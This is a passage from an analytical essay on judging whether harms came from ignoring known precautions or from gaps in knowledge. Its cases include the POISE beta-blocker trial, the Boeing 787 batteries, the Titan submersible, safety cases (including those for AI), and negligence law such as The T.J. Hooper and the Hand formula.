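Care also fell short of the standard outside Michigan's hospitals. *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States* (McGlynn, Asch and colleagues, 2003) examined the medical records of 6,712 adults in 12 metropolitan areas. Using national guidelines and the medical literature, the researchers wrote specific checks, such as whether a patient with a hip fracture got antibiotics on the day of surgery. Panels of nine specialists rated each check for validity. The study used the 439 checks with a median score of at least 7 out of 9, which covered 30 conditions and preventive care. On average, patients received 54.9% of the care that the checks called for. The figure ranged from 79% for cataracts to 11% for alcohol dependence.

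Failure to give recommended care (46%) was much more common than giving care that was not recommended and might do harm (11%). Poor record-keeping may explain part of the shortfall, and McGlynn and colleagues thought another method might have raised the scores by as much as 10 percentage points. Only 37% of eligible adults were in the study, which could bias the result in either direction. In an editorial quoted in The Gray Sheet's *NEJM quality of care*, Earl Steinberg of Johns Hopkins University warned against reading the result as a 50-50 chance of getting adequate care for a given condition. The result is also not a rate of adoption failures, because most people who miss a recommended test or vaccine are not harmed by missing it.

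No recent study has repeated the original on the same terms. *Disparities in receipt of recommended care among younger versus older medicare beneficiaries* found that patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans, got 72% of recommended care between 2001 and 2008, but it used different checks. A newer figure covers only vaccines. *Surveillance of Vaccination Coverage Among Adult Populations* found that in 2018, up to 87.5% of insured adults who had seen a doctor at least ten times in the past year reported missing one or more recommended vaccines. This measure is harsher because missing a single vaccine is enough to count. *Relationship of Income and Health Care Coverage* (Fox and Shaw, 2014) cites an estimate that recommended preventive care could prevent 100,000 American deaths a year.

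The case of beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart and lower blood pressure, shows why it is risky to conclude that the remedy is to make doctors follow guidelines. One of the lapses that McGlynn and colleagues singled out was that only 45% of heart attack patients received beta-blockers, although trials had shown that the drugs saved lives in this group. In the same years, American health bodies were encouraging doctors to give beta-blockers to people about to have surgery as well.

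### Beta-blockers before surgery

The reasoning was sensible. Surgery releases stress hormones that make the heart beat faster and need more oxygen, and some patients have heart attacks as a result. Beta-blockers dampen the effect of those hormones. In 1999 a Dutch team led by Don Poldermans published DECREASE I, a trial of 112 high-risk patients having major surgery on their blood vessels. *Assessment and Management of Ischaemic Heart Disease in Non-Cardiac Surgery* reports that 34% of those given standard care died of cardiac causes or had a non-fatal heart attack, compared with 3.4% of those who also took a beta-blocker. The team stopped the trial early because the difference was so large.

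Official approval followed quickly. In 2001 the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which later paid for most of the Michigan project, published a report that ranked beta-blockers around surgery second among practices for preventing surgical deaths. *Quantity Over Quality* reports that other American bodies put the drugs on a list of 30 safe practices and made their use a measure of hospital quality. A doctor who withheld them could therefore score badly. In 2007 the ACC/AHA recommended the drugs for some surgical patients, relying on retrospective studies and two small trials, according to *Addressing the Global Burden of Trauma in Major Surgery*.

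The large trial came a year later. In *Effects of extended-release metoprolol succinate in patients undergoing non-cardiac surgery (POISE trial)*, Devereaux, Yang and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 8,351 patients at 190 hospitals in 23 countries to the beta-blocker metoprolol or a placebo. Patients took the first dose two to four hours before surgery and continued for 30 days. On metoprolol, 5.8% of patients died of cardiovascular causes or had a non-fatal heart attack or non-fatal cardiac arrest, against 6.9% on the placebo, so the drug worked by the main measure the researchers had chosen in advance. But 3.1% of patients on metoprolol died from any cause, against 2.3% on the placebo, and 1.0% had a stroke, against 0.5%. The margin of error for the relative increase in deaths runs from 3% to 74%, so the increase could be quite small, but the trial gave no sign that the drug saved lives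 overall.

Devereaux and colleagues also pooled the deaths from eight trials. Beta-blockers had no significant effect on deaths when the analysis included DECREASE I, a small Dutch trial with an extreme result, but they raised the risk of death by 29% when it was excluded.

Then the Dutch research came into doubt. In October 2012 Poldermans's former employer, the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, published the final report of an investigation. The investigating committee could not guarantee the reliability of the findings in three later DECREASE studies, according to Retraction Watch's *Final report on cardiology researcher Poldermans confirms claims of misconduct* (2012). Poldermans accepted responsibility for some misconduct but denied fraud, according to CardioExchange's *Erasmus Medical Center Releases Final Report on Cardiovascular Research Scandal* (2012). The committee did not examine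 DECREASE I because the study was too old to fall within its remit.

An evidence grade offers little protection against fraudulent data, because graders classify a study by the design the researchers report and assume they carried it out. Checking the data does help. The POISE team audited its own hospitals, found fraudulent data from sites in Iran and Colombia, and excluded 947 patients before anyone on the operations committee had seen the results.

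The American agency behind the 2001 report withdrew its general endorsement in 2013. By 2014 the ACC/AHA was telling doctors to keep patients on beta-blockers if they already took them, but not to start the drugs on the day of surgery. It is still uncertain whether starting them earlier, as the Dutch team did, helps. *Perioperative beta blockade in noncardiac surgery* (2014) concluded that without the DECREASE studies there was too little data to say. Some researchers still see a benefit. In a Swedish study of hip-fracture patients, *A nationwide observational cohort study of the relationship between beta-blockade and survival*, those on beta-blockers were less likely to die within 90 days. But patients were not randomly assigned to take the drugs, so the study cannot outweigh POISE on whether to start them just before an operation.

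### When following the standard does the harm

The 2007 recommendation was written, dated and specific, and a competent body had agreed on it. It passes question 1 but only half of question 2 because, like the Northridge connection, it was unsound despite that agreement. An earthquake exposed the error at Northridge, but detecting a few extra deaths per thousand operations takes a very large trial.

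The POISE results show what a campaign for compliance would have done. For every 1,000 patients treated, Devereaux and colleagues estimated 15 fewer heart attacks, eight more deaths and five more strokes. Suppose a group of hospitals operates on 10,000 similar patients a year and gives 40% of them the drug in this way. If managers raise that to 100%, the hospitals get a perfect score for quality and another 6,000 patients get the drug. Those patients then have about 90 fewer heart attacks, 48 more deaths and 30 more strokes.

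How to classify a death caused by the drug depends on the date. If a doctor started metoprolol just before an operation in 2007, on official advice, the death is closest to a knowledge gap, though two trials published in 2006 had already failed to find a benefit. If the data behind the advice were unreliable, there may also have been an earlier adoption failure by the people who should have checked them. From May 2008 the danger was public, and a hospital that kept using the POISE regimen had much less excuse, regardless of its guideline. A doctor who ignored the advice in 2007 broke a standard but may have saved lives.

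The easiest mistake is to look only at the harm the standard was meant to prevent. For example, a patient might have had a heart attack after surgery in 2007, apparently because the doctor had not prescribed a beta-blocker, as the written standard then in force required. Because the drug does prevent some heart attacks, an investigator who skipped question 2 could easily call this an adoption failure. But in POISE, the beta-blocker metoprolol cut the risk of a heart attack by only about 27%, so it probably would not have prevented this one, and it would have raised the patient's risk of dying.

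## Checking that the standard covered a new kind of design

Question 4 is whether the standard covered the case. The people who write safety rules know they can't foresee every design, and in several industries they have also written procedures for approving new ones. An investigator therefore has to look for such a procedure as well as for a rule about the design itself. A firm with a new product will often say, perhaps correctly, that the existing rules weren't written with such a product in mind, but that is a poor excuse if the firm skipped the procedure for approving new designs.

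### How aviation regulators approve new designs

Most US safety rules for airliners cover a particular part, such as a seat or a fuel tank, but 14 CFR 25.1309 applies to an aircraft's systems in general. It requires any catastrophic failure, meaning one that would probably destroy the aircraft and kill people, to be "extremely improbable". The rule gives no number, but guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) interprets this as happening no more than about once per billion flight hours on average.

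Regulators got that figure by working backwards from accident records. Airliners had averaged about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. To do no worse, a new airliner's systems could together cause at most one such accident per 10 million hours. Regulators then guessed that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, which leaves a limit of one per billion flight hours for each.

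A target like this applies to any design, so a manufacturer can't claim that the rule doesn't cover a new one. But a billion hours is about 114,000 years, and nobody can test for that long. Manufacturers instead calculate the risk from how often components fail and how those failures can combine. The accuracy of the calculation depends on how much they know about component failures, and they may know little about those of a new technology.

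For this reason, if the FAA finds that the existing rules are inadequate because of a "novel or unusual design feature", it also writes special conditions for that aircraft under 14 CFR 21.16. These must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules. The FAA normally publishes a draft for comment, and the manufacturer must show that the aircraft meets the final conditions before the FAA approves the design.

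The lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787 show how this works, and how it can go wrong.

1. The hazard. The FAA had written its battery rules for lead-acid and nickel-cadmium batteries. Lithium-ion batteries are more prone to thermal runaway, in which a cell heats itself faster and faster, and some contain a flammable liquid.
2. The requirement. In 2007 the FAA issued nine special conditions. One was that the design must rule out self-sustaining, uncontrolled rises in temperature or pressure. Another was that explosive or toxic gases must not build up to hazardous levels in the aircraft.
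3. The means of compliance. Boeing relied on analysis and tests. In one test, engineers drove a nail into a cell to cause a short circuit, and the cell gave off smoke but did not catch fire. Boeing concluded that a short circuit would stay within one cell, and estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours.

In January 2013 two of these batteries failed within ten days, one in an aircraft parked at Boston and one in flight over Japan. The 787 fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. Boeing's estimate implied at most 0.01 expected failures in that time. Nobody died, but regulators grounded the fleet until Boeing had added insulation between the cells and a steel box around the battery. US accident investigators concluded in 2014 that a short circuit in one cell had spread to the others. They faulted Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of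 a short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing this omission.

The special conditions covered the case and required the right thing, so the answer to question 4 is yes. But the evidence that Boeing had met them was flawed. This is closest to an adoption failure, although Boeing believed it had complied and was wrong about how far a short circuit could spread. The case is also a reason to be cautious about numerical targets, because a calculated risk can be very small just because somebody left a way of failing out of the calculation.

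### Safety cases

A regulator can also judge a new design without a detailed rulebook by asking the developer for a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and others, including carmakers and health services, have since adopted it. The developer identifies the hazards, decides how much risk is acceptable, explains how the design controls each hazard, and backs each step with evidence. The developer should start the safety case during design and keep it up to date until the system goes out of use.

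Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, think much of this work uses the term without fully following the method. For example, one published outline supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack with evidence but no argument for why that evidence is enough. Their larger complaint is that AI safety cases mostly defend a finished model at release. They write that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

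The main objection to safety cases is that they are weak where people understand the hazards poorly. The argument starts from a list of hazards. A reader can check how well the developer has dealt with each one but can't easily see which hazards are missing. Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and frontier AI has no agreed threshold. Critics add that a developer who has to argue for safety will look for evidence that supports the argument. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Safety engineers call a case "paper safety" when it only rubber-stamps a decision already made.

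Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, so it can change as people learn. That is a good answer if early failures are small and instructive, but it is less reassuring if the first serious failure kills everyone on board.

A safety case can still be useful to an investigator after a failure. If the developer listed a hazard, knew a way to control it and did nothing, that is strong evidence of an adoption failure. If the hazard isn't on the list, the investigator has to find out whether others in the field knew about it.

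### The rules that existed for the Titan

The American company OceanGate built the submersible Titan to take paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, about 3,800 metres down in the North Atlantic. Its hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder with a titanium dome at each end. On 18 June 2023 the hull collapsed during a dive and killed all five people on board, including the chief executive, Stockton Rush.

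The Titan's hull was new in both shape and material. Deep-diving submersibles usually have a spherical metal hull because a sphere spreads the pressure evenly, but such a hull typically holds no more than three people. OceanGate wanted a hull that could hold five and was light enough to transport cheaply.

Owners normally show that a vessel is sound by having a classification society "class" it. These societies are private bodies that write rules for building ships, review the plans, watch the important tests and inspect the vessel in service. Nine of the 12 leading societies had rules that could have applied to a submersible like the Titan, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025). Using them was normal practice. All nine of the other active crewed submersibles that could dive below 4,000 metres had either a classification society's review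 or a military standard behind them, according to *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator.

None of these societies had rules for a carbon-fibre hull. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) did not permit the material for hulls that hold people underwater. It had provisions for novel designs but had never used them to approve such a hull. The Norwegian society DNV considered carbon fibre unsuitable for heavy compression. If question 4 is only whether a rule described this kind of hull, the answer is no.

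But there was a written procedure for new materials. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which issued the boiler code of 1914, also publishes a standard for pressure vessels that hold people. An appendix explains how a designer can ask the society's committee to approve a non-standard design, and what tests to run first. OceanGate rated the Titan for 4,000 metres, so "working pressure" in the table means the pressure at that depth.

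| What the test checks | Test in the appendix | What OceanGate did with the final type of hull |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Three full-size hulls survive six times the working pressure | Built only one, and never tested the type to destruction |
| Long loading | A hull survives 10,000 hours under pressure, or a test at higher pressure | Had the hull at the test facility for about a week |
| Repeated dives | A hull goes through many pressure cycles; the number of approved dives is half the number of cycles, minus 1,000 | Ran no test of how many dives the hull would last |
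| The actual hull | One hour at 1.5 times the working pressure | Tested it to the equivalent of 4,200 metres, or 1.05 times |
| Honesty | An independent body witnesses and signs off every test | Abandoned classification in 2018 |

These tests are severe. Approval for 50 dives would take 2,100 test cycles. Six times the working pressure is equivalent to a depth of about 24,000 metres, more than twice as deep as any ocean. OceanGate's own analysis predicted that the final cylinder would collapse at about 7,500 metres. Even the test at 1.5 times the working pressure was not feasible, because the titanium around the window might have deformed at depths beyond 4,200 metres. The committee had approved non-metal vessels before, but for uses such as medical chambers, which hold in pressures of 80 pounds per square inch or less, whereas a hull at the depth of the *Titanic* must withstand more than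 5,500 pounds per square inch from outside.

Rush therefore had a point when he complained that the standards left no room for his hull, but a standard can cover a design by ruling it out. It is also fair to ask question 2, whether the appendix was sound. Submersibles had a very good safety record under the established rules, but they were made of other materials. Their record therefore can't show that six times is the right margin for carbon fibre, though it would be hard to argue that 1.05 times was enough.

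The appendix was voluntary, but OceanGate also faced legal requirements. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, any submersible with at least one paying passenger needs an official inspection. OceanGate called its customers "mission specialists", charged them up to $250,000 each and never arranged an inspection. The Coast Guard would not have certified the trip anyway, since it limits passenger submersibles to 150 feet, about as deep as scuba divers can go to rescue people. In Washington State, where OceanGate built the Titan, the Board of Boiler Rules must also approve pressure vessels of "special design". Investigators found no evidence that OceanGate contacted the board.

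### The industry's letter and OceanGate's defence

In March 2018, more than 20 submersible professionals signed a letter to Rush, usually credited to the Marine Technology Society (2018) although the society never formally sent it. They agreed that a programme of performance tests was a valid way to check new technology, and asked that, at a minimum, DNV or ABS review and witness tests on a prototype. They did not ask OceanGate to give up carbon fibre. They also objected that OceanGate's marketing promised to meet or exceed DNV's safety standards when the company apparently had no intention of following DNV's rules.

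Rush saw the letter. He discussed a draft by phone with William Kohnen, a leading member of the society, and the two "agreed to disagree", according to Inquirer News' *Missing Titanic sub*. One signatory later told investigators that Rush had called classification "too expensive" and "not doable". Fortune (2024) reported that Kohnen, at a public hearing after the accident, rejected the idea that OceanGate could not have tested the Titan thoroughly before using it.

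For an investigator, this letter is nearly as useful as a standard because it is dated, names a specific precaution, and comes from the people whose job it was to know. It also called for much less than the engineers' appendix did, so it is harder to argue that OceanGate faced an impossible demand.

In a February 2019 blog post, "Why Isn't Titan Classed?", OceanGate argued that operators' mistakes cause most accidents and that classification does little to prevent them. It also said that approval of a new design could take years, and that bringing outsiders up to speed on every innovation was "anathema" to working quickly. OceanGate said it relied instead on a 25-point risk assessment before each dive and on sensors that monitored the hull.

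The argument about operators shows that classification is not enough, but OceanGate could still have needed it. The complaint about delay is probably accurate, but aircraft makers accept the same delay. OceanGate had its own checks, but the U.S. Coast Guard could not find any dive that the company had cancelled because of its risk scores. Rush admitted in 2022 that designers who leave established practice find it hard to judge how far they have strayed from it, which is a good reason to ask someone else to judge.

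### What the investigators found

OceanGate built two full-size hulls. The first cracked in 2019 after about 50 dives. The director of engineering refused to approve a trip to the *Titanic* in it and lost his job soon afterwards. For the replacement, OceanGate tested two one-third-scale models. One imploded at a pressure equivalent to a depth of 2,800 metres, and engineers stopped the test of the other at 2,500 metres because it was about to fail.

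OceanGate blamed wrinkles in the carbon fibre and changed the process, curing the hull as five separate one-inch layers with glue between them. It never made a test model this way, and the first thing it built with the new process was the hull that carried passengers. When the NTSB examined offcuts from that hull, it found wrinkles, pores in the carbon fibre and gaps in the glue.

The hull reached the *Titanic* 13 times. On 15 July 2022, as it came up from dive 80, people on board and in a boat nearby heard a loud bang. The NTSB concluded that some of the hull's layers had probably separated. The hull's strain gauges, which measure how far a material deforms, had recorded a change, but OceanGate missed it by plotting the readings against time. The investigators plotted them against depth, which is close to the standard way of studying how a material responds to load, and found that the hull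 had behaved differently starting with the next dive.

OceanGate had, in effect, an informal safety case for continuing to dive. It assumed that a weakening hull would get noisier, and that its sensors would warn the pilot in time to retire the hull. The evidence came from earlier hulls and models, which OceanGate had made differently. After dive 80 the sensors picked up some activity, but none that would have set off an alarm. Nobody had seen a hull of this type fail, so the case was weak where critics of safety cases would expect.

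The company made three more dives that month, then left the Titan outdoors in Newfoundland into the winter. In 2023 it towed the craft about 2,900 nautical miles through open ocean, whereas earlier expeditions had carried it on deck. Dive 88 was the first attempt that year to get near the wreck, and the hull collapsed at about 3,350 metres.

The two agencies largely agree on the cause. The U.S. Coast Guard called the deaths preventable and put most of the blame on OceanGate's failure to follow established engineering practice for safety, testing and maintenance. The NTSB blamed an inadequate engineering process that never established how strong or durable the hull was. Both criticised the regulations. The Coast Guard added that in 2018 the federal workplace safety agency failed to promptly investigate a whistleblower's complaint about OceanGate, and so missed a chance to intervene before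 OceanGate tested the first hull.

### Separating the adoption failure from the knowledge gap

Some things about the Titan were unknown. Nobody could have said how many dives a hull of glued carbon-fibre layers would survive, or what freezing weather and a long tow would do to it. The NTSB concluded that the final damage to the hull, which occurred after dive 82, was "of unknown origin".

Engineers did not need to know how the hull would age to know that they should test it, have someone independent check the results, and keep passengers out until that was done. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute the deaths to a knowledge gap. Engineers find out how a hull ages through tests to destruction and repeated pressure cycles, so OceanGate was also responsible for much of what it didn't know.

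The evidence on question 3 is unusually good. With the central-line infections in Michigan, it was hard to say whether the precautions would have saved any particular patient. But the Titan could not have passed the tests in the appendix, so if OceanGate had respected the result, the final dive would not have taken place, even if no one had learned how to build a better craft.

Suppose OceanGate had built a stronger hull, passed every test under DNV's supervision and monitored the hull competently, but its layers had still separated because of frost damage that nobody in the field had thought to test for. The deaths would then have resulted from a knowledge gap rather than an adoption failure, and the right response would have been research and a new test.

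The strong version of the argument covers OceanGate's decision to skip the tests and the outside review, because both were in a written standard. It applies less clearly to the decision to keep diving after the bang. No submersible standard said how to monitor a carbon-fibre hull or when to retire one, and ABS knew of no other submersible with such a monitoring system. Still, a loud bang from the hull at sea, followed by a change in the readings that a standard method would have revealed, was reason enough to stop and inspect it. Under the weak version, continuing to dive also counts as an adoption failure, but only on the basis of what a competent engineer should have known.

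## Judging conduct where no written standard exists

Question 5 is whether an omission was inexcusable even though no written standard applied to it. The strong version never reaches this question, but judges can't easily avoid it. When someone sues over an injury, the court has to decide whether the defendant took enough care, even if nobody in the trade has written down how much is enough. Lawyers call the required level the standard of care, and someone who falls short of it and causes harm is negligent. The best-known American case on setting that level without a code is about two tugboats.

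### Two tugs without working radios

On 7 March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Hampton Roads, Virginia, for ports to the north, each towing three barges of coal. The weather was still fair around midnight on 8 March, when they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. By noon the next day both were in a gale near Atlantic City. The last barge in each tow sprang a leak, and both sank on 10 March, after the tugs had taken off their crews.

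Four other tugs had left Virginia the same afternoon with three loaded barges each, and all four took shelter at the breakwater on 8 March. Three of their masters, who testified at the trial, had heard radio forecasts that the wind would shift to the east and strengthen. The trial judge, Coxe (1931), concluded in *The T.J. Hooper* that none of these tugs would have stopped without the forecasts, although two of the masters admitted that seeing other tugs go in had influenced them.

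The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had radios too, but the sets belonged to the masters, and neither worked properly. The master of the *Montrose*, whose set was home-made, said that he "certainly would have gone into Breakwater" if he had heard the forecasts. No law required a tug to carry a receiver. The federal radio statute applied to ships carrying 50 or more people, and it required transmitters so that a ship could call for help.

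Coxe held the tugs' owner liable mainly because of custom. One master had testified that 90% of coastwise tugs carried radios, and Coxe found their use almost universal. On appeal in 1932, Learned Hand upheld the result but rejected this finding. He wrote that only one company had equipped its tugs with receivers and that the rest relied on their crews (opinion reprinted in Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, 1932). The two judges were probably counting different things, since many tugs could have had a radio on board that the owner neither supplied nor maintained.

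Hand then held that the owner could not escape liability just because the trade had not yet generally adopted receivers. He reasoned that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, and added that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

These lines go further than the case required. Hand himself wrote that there was "no custom at all", since some tugs had receivers and others did not, so he needed to say only that the owners who thought radios necessary were right and the others were too slack. Later courts have applied the broader principle with some care. Go Syfert cites a 1996 federal appeals decision for the point that judges should not find that a whole trade has lagged without good reason.

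The case is a good counterexample to the strong version because the remedy was so clear. Tug owners needed to buy receivers and keep them working, which required no research and is what one would recommend after an adoption failure. If the strong version withholds that label because no rulebook mentioned receivers, the label no longer indicates where effort should go next.

A defender of the strong version could reply that Coxe found a near-universal practice, so the trade did have a consensus but hadn't written it down. That may be true, but a defender who argues this drops the requirement that the standard be written. Hand's opinion also involves some hindsight. He wrote in 1932 that a suitable receiver "can now be got at small cost", four years after the barges sank. The *Menominee*'s master testified that the company had equipped all its seagoing tugs with receivers before March 1928,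 which is better evidence of what was available at the time, although Coxe elsewhere described the *Menominee*'s set as the master's own.

The state of the barges also contributed to the losses, along with the missing forecasts. One lost barge had been leaking at least a foot of water a day before the voyage, and a leak of more than five inches a day made a barge unfit for sea. The other was overloaded, and its master had protested. Hand thought sound barges would probably have survived the gale, and the courts split the loss between the tugs' owners and the barges' owners.

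### Hand's formula

Hand (1947) later suggested a way to work out how much care is enough, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. The case concerned the barge *Anna C*, which broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Tugs with pumps were close enough to save it, but the bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had been away for 21 hours, so nobody on board noticed the leak.

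According to Hand, an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (*P*), the size of the loss if it happens (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if *B* is less than *P* × *L*. Hand held that the *Anna C* should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, but he left open whether one also had to be there at night, which he thought custom might properly decide.

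Hand put no figures into the formula. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a receiver for a tug in 1928 cost $100 a year to buy and maintain, and that a barge and its coal were worth $40,000. *P* is the chance that, in a given year, a tug without a receiver loses a barge that a forecast would have saved.

| Yearly chance of such a loss (*P*) | Expected loss (*P* × *L*) | Burden (*B*) | Is it negligent to go without? |
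|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $400 | $100 | Yes |
| 1 in 400 | $100 | $100 | Break-even |
| 1 in 2,000 | $20 | $100 | No |

The result depends on *P*, and no tug owner in 1928 could have said which row was right. Two years after the *Anna C* case, Hand (1949) wrote in *Moisan v. Loftus et al* that one could in theory estimate the probability from statistics if they were available, but that "they never are". He called such equations "illusory" and thought they at most helped a court see which factor mattered in a particular case.

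An investigator can still use the formula by solving it for *P*. The precaution is worth taking if *P* is greater than *B* divided by *L*, which is 0.25% for the tug. Judging whether a risk is above or below some level is often easier than estimating it from nothing. The health policy scholar Daniel Kessler gives a medical example exactly at break-even, in which a $500 test has a 1% chance of adding a year of life for patients who value that year at $50,000.

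The formula works less well for the worst harms. If a precaution costs $10 million and the possible loss is $10 trillion, the break-even probability is one in a million. Nobody can tell whether the real probability of an event that has never happened is above or below that, and a person who can imagine a bad enough disaster can justify almost any expense. The formula alone may therefore do little to show whether a precaution was warranted for a new technology that could cause a catastrophe.

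Some legal scholars reject the Hand formula for a different reason. Wright (2003) argues in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"* that most people think it unjust to expose others to a substantial risk for one's own benefit, even if one expects to gain more than they lose. If that is right, *B* < *P* × *L* is enough to show that an omission was unreasonable, but a firm can't clear itself merely by showing that the precaution would have cost it more than the expected harm to others.

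### The case for leaving it to the trade

The legal scholar Richard Epstein gave the best-known defence of custom in *The Path to the T. J. Hooper* (1992). The argument is strongest where the people at risk have a contract with the people taking the precautions. Barge owners, for example, hire tugs and can pay more for a safer one. Over many voyages, the customs of the trade should come to reflect what safety is worth to both sides, whereas a judge has never run a tug and sees a single accident in hindsight.

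Custom is less reliable when the victims are strangers, because a firm has little reason to consider losses it doesn't bear, and when a device is new, because a trade needs time to find out what works. In the tug case the victims were not strangers, which favored relying on custom, but the device was new, which weighed against it. Hand also had unusually good evidence for a judge second-guessing a trade, because four masters had faced the same decision on the same night and three of them explained it in court.

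Courts have traditionally trusted doctors' customs more than business customs. In most American malpractice cases, a doctor who did what other doctors would have done was not negligent. The Washington Supreme Court departed from this approach in 1974.

Barbara Helling first saw two eye specialists in 1959 for nearsightedness, and returned many times in the 1960s with eye irritation, which they attributed to her contact lenses. In October 1968 one of them measured her eye pressure for the first time and found glaucoma, a disease in which high pressure can damage the optic nerve. She was 32 and had lost nearly all her peripheral vision. When she sued, experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 people of that age had the disease.

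In *Helling v. Carey*, Hunter (1974) wrote for the majority that the doctors were negligent anyway, because the test was cheap, simple and harmless, and would have caught the disease in time. Hunter quoted Hand's lines about the tugs and held that it was up to the courts to decide what care patients under 40 needed.

The medical response was hostile, and its arguments have held up rather well. Peizer (1975), in *Physicians and Surgeons—Malpractice—Court Disregard for the Standard of the Profession*, pointed out that the test could scratch the cornea, that some people with high pressure don't have glaucoma, and that some people with normal pressure do. Peizer also feared that doctors would start ordering every cheap test to protect themselves, and compared the one-in-25,000 risk with risks of around 1% that other courts had let doctors take. That comparison is weaker, because the 1% risks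 came from useful treatments, and because a very cheap test can be worth doing even when the risk is very small.

False alarms do matter, because the disease is rare. If 2% of younger patients had high pressure without glaucoma (another invented figure), doctors who tested 25,000 younger patients would find one case of glaucoma and send about 500 healthy people for more tests, and perhaps treatment.

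Later reviews of the evidence didn't support the court's ruling either. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which assesses screening, found good evidence that testing detects glaucoma early and that early treatment slows the loss of visual field. But it could not tell whether screening left people with better working vision or quality of life, and it found that treatment could irritate the eyes and raise the risk of cataracts, according to a summary in UNLV's *Chapter 4.B.3*. It again found the evidence insufficient in 2022. KevinMD's *Open angle glaucoma to screen or not to screen* (2022) objects that Black and Hispanic people should be screened because they get glaucoma more often and more severely. That could justify testing some groups, but not a rule for everyone under 40.

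In 1975, Washington's legislature passed a statute meant to overturn the decision by requiring patients to prove that a doctor lacked the skill, care and learning of others in the profession. The state's Supreme Court held in *Gates v. Jensen* in 1979 that reasonable prudence could still require more of a doctor than the profession's usual practice.

In both *Helling* and *The T.J. Hooper*, a court required a cheap device that much of the trade did not use. In *The T.J. Hooper*, some tug masters had used radios and sheltered from the storm as a result. In *Helling*, by contrast, no expert criticised the profession's rule, and nobody had shown that routine testing of young people did more good than harm. On the evidence then available, Helling's loss of sight was not clearly an adoption failure, even though the court was right that the doctors could have done the test.

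Justice Utter, who agreed with the result, had doubts about calling the doctors careless when they had done everything their profession prescribed. He preferred to say that an innocent patient should not have to bear the loss. This is close to strict liability, under which a person pays for a harm without being at fault. It is a respectable reason for awarding damages, but it lets a court make someone pay for a knowledge gap. A judgment against a firm therefore doesn't settle whether the failure was an adoption failure or a knowledge gap.

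### When the experts disagree

English courts defer more to doctors. In 1954 a psychiatric patient named John Bolam had electroconvulsive therapy at a London hospital without a muscle-relaxant drug, and the convulsions fractured his hips. Some doctors routinely used relaxants, while others thought the drugs carried their own risk. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

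The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, limited this rule in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to come when called. Coming would have helped only if the doctor had put a tube into the boy's airway, and the experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have done so. The Lords held that a judge may reject expert opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis, but said this would rarely happen. They accepted the defence's expert evidence, and the family lost.

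The English and American approaches differ most when a trade is divided. Hand blamed the tug owners who had no receivers, while an English judge applying *Bolam* would have asked whether a responsible body of owners had chosen to do without them. An investigator can usefully add the question from *Bolitho*, whether the people who left out the precaution had a reason and whether that reason was sound. The doctors who avoided relaxants had a reason, but nothing in either tugboat opinion suggests that any owner had considered receivers and decided against them.

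### What a manufacturer could have known

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853, an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. The directive expressly includes software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still applies to products already on sale, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software that isn't part of a physical object.

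Under the new directive, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The relevant time is when the product went on the market or while the manufacturer still controlled it, for instance through updates. Member states may remove this defence for some kinds of product.

The test is the most advanced knowledge that was accessible, regardless of what the manufacturer actually knew. The EU's Court of Justice had interpreted the same defence in the 1985 directive this way in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), holding that the test does not depend on the industry's practices and safety standards. A company could therefore follow every written standard and still lose because of a defect that researchers had described only in a journal.

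The defence is a poor substitute for question 5, though, because it concerns whether anyone could have discovered the defect, whereas an adoption failure requires a known precaution. Suppose researchers publish a way to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions, and nobody knows how to prevent it. A company that then markets the chatbot can't claim that the defect was undiscoverable. But the resulting harm still comes from a knowledge gap, unless the company could reasonably have prevented it in another way, such as by restricting access or delaying the release.

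### Why programmers have no standard of care of their own

Software developers have never had much professional custom for courts to defer to. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a dispute about a business computer system that did not do what the seller had promised, a federal judge in New Jersey declined to recognise a new claim of "computer malpractice". The judge reasoned that work does not carry extra liability just because it is technically complex and important to business.

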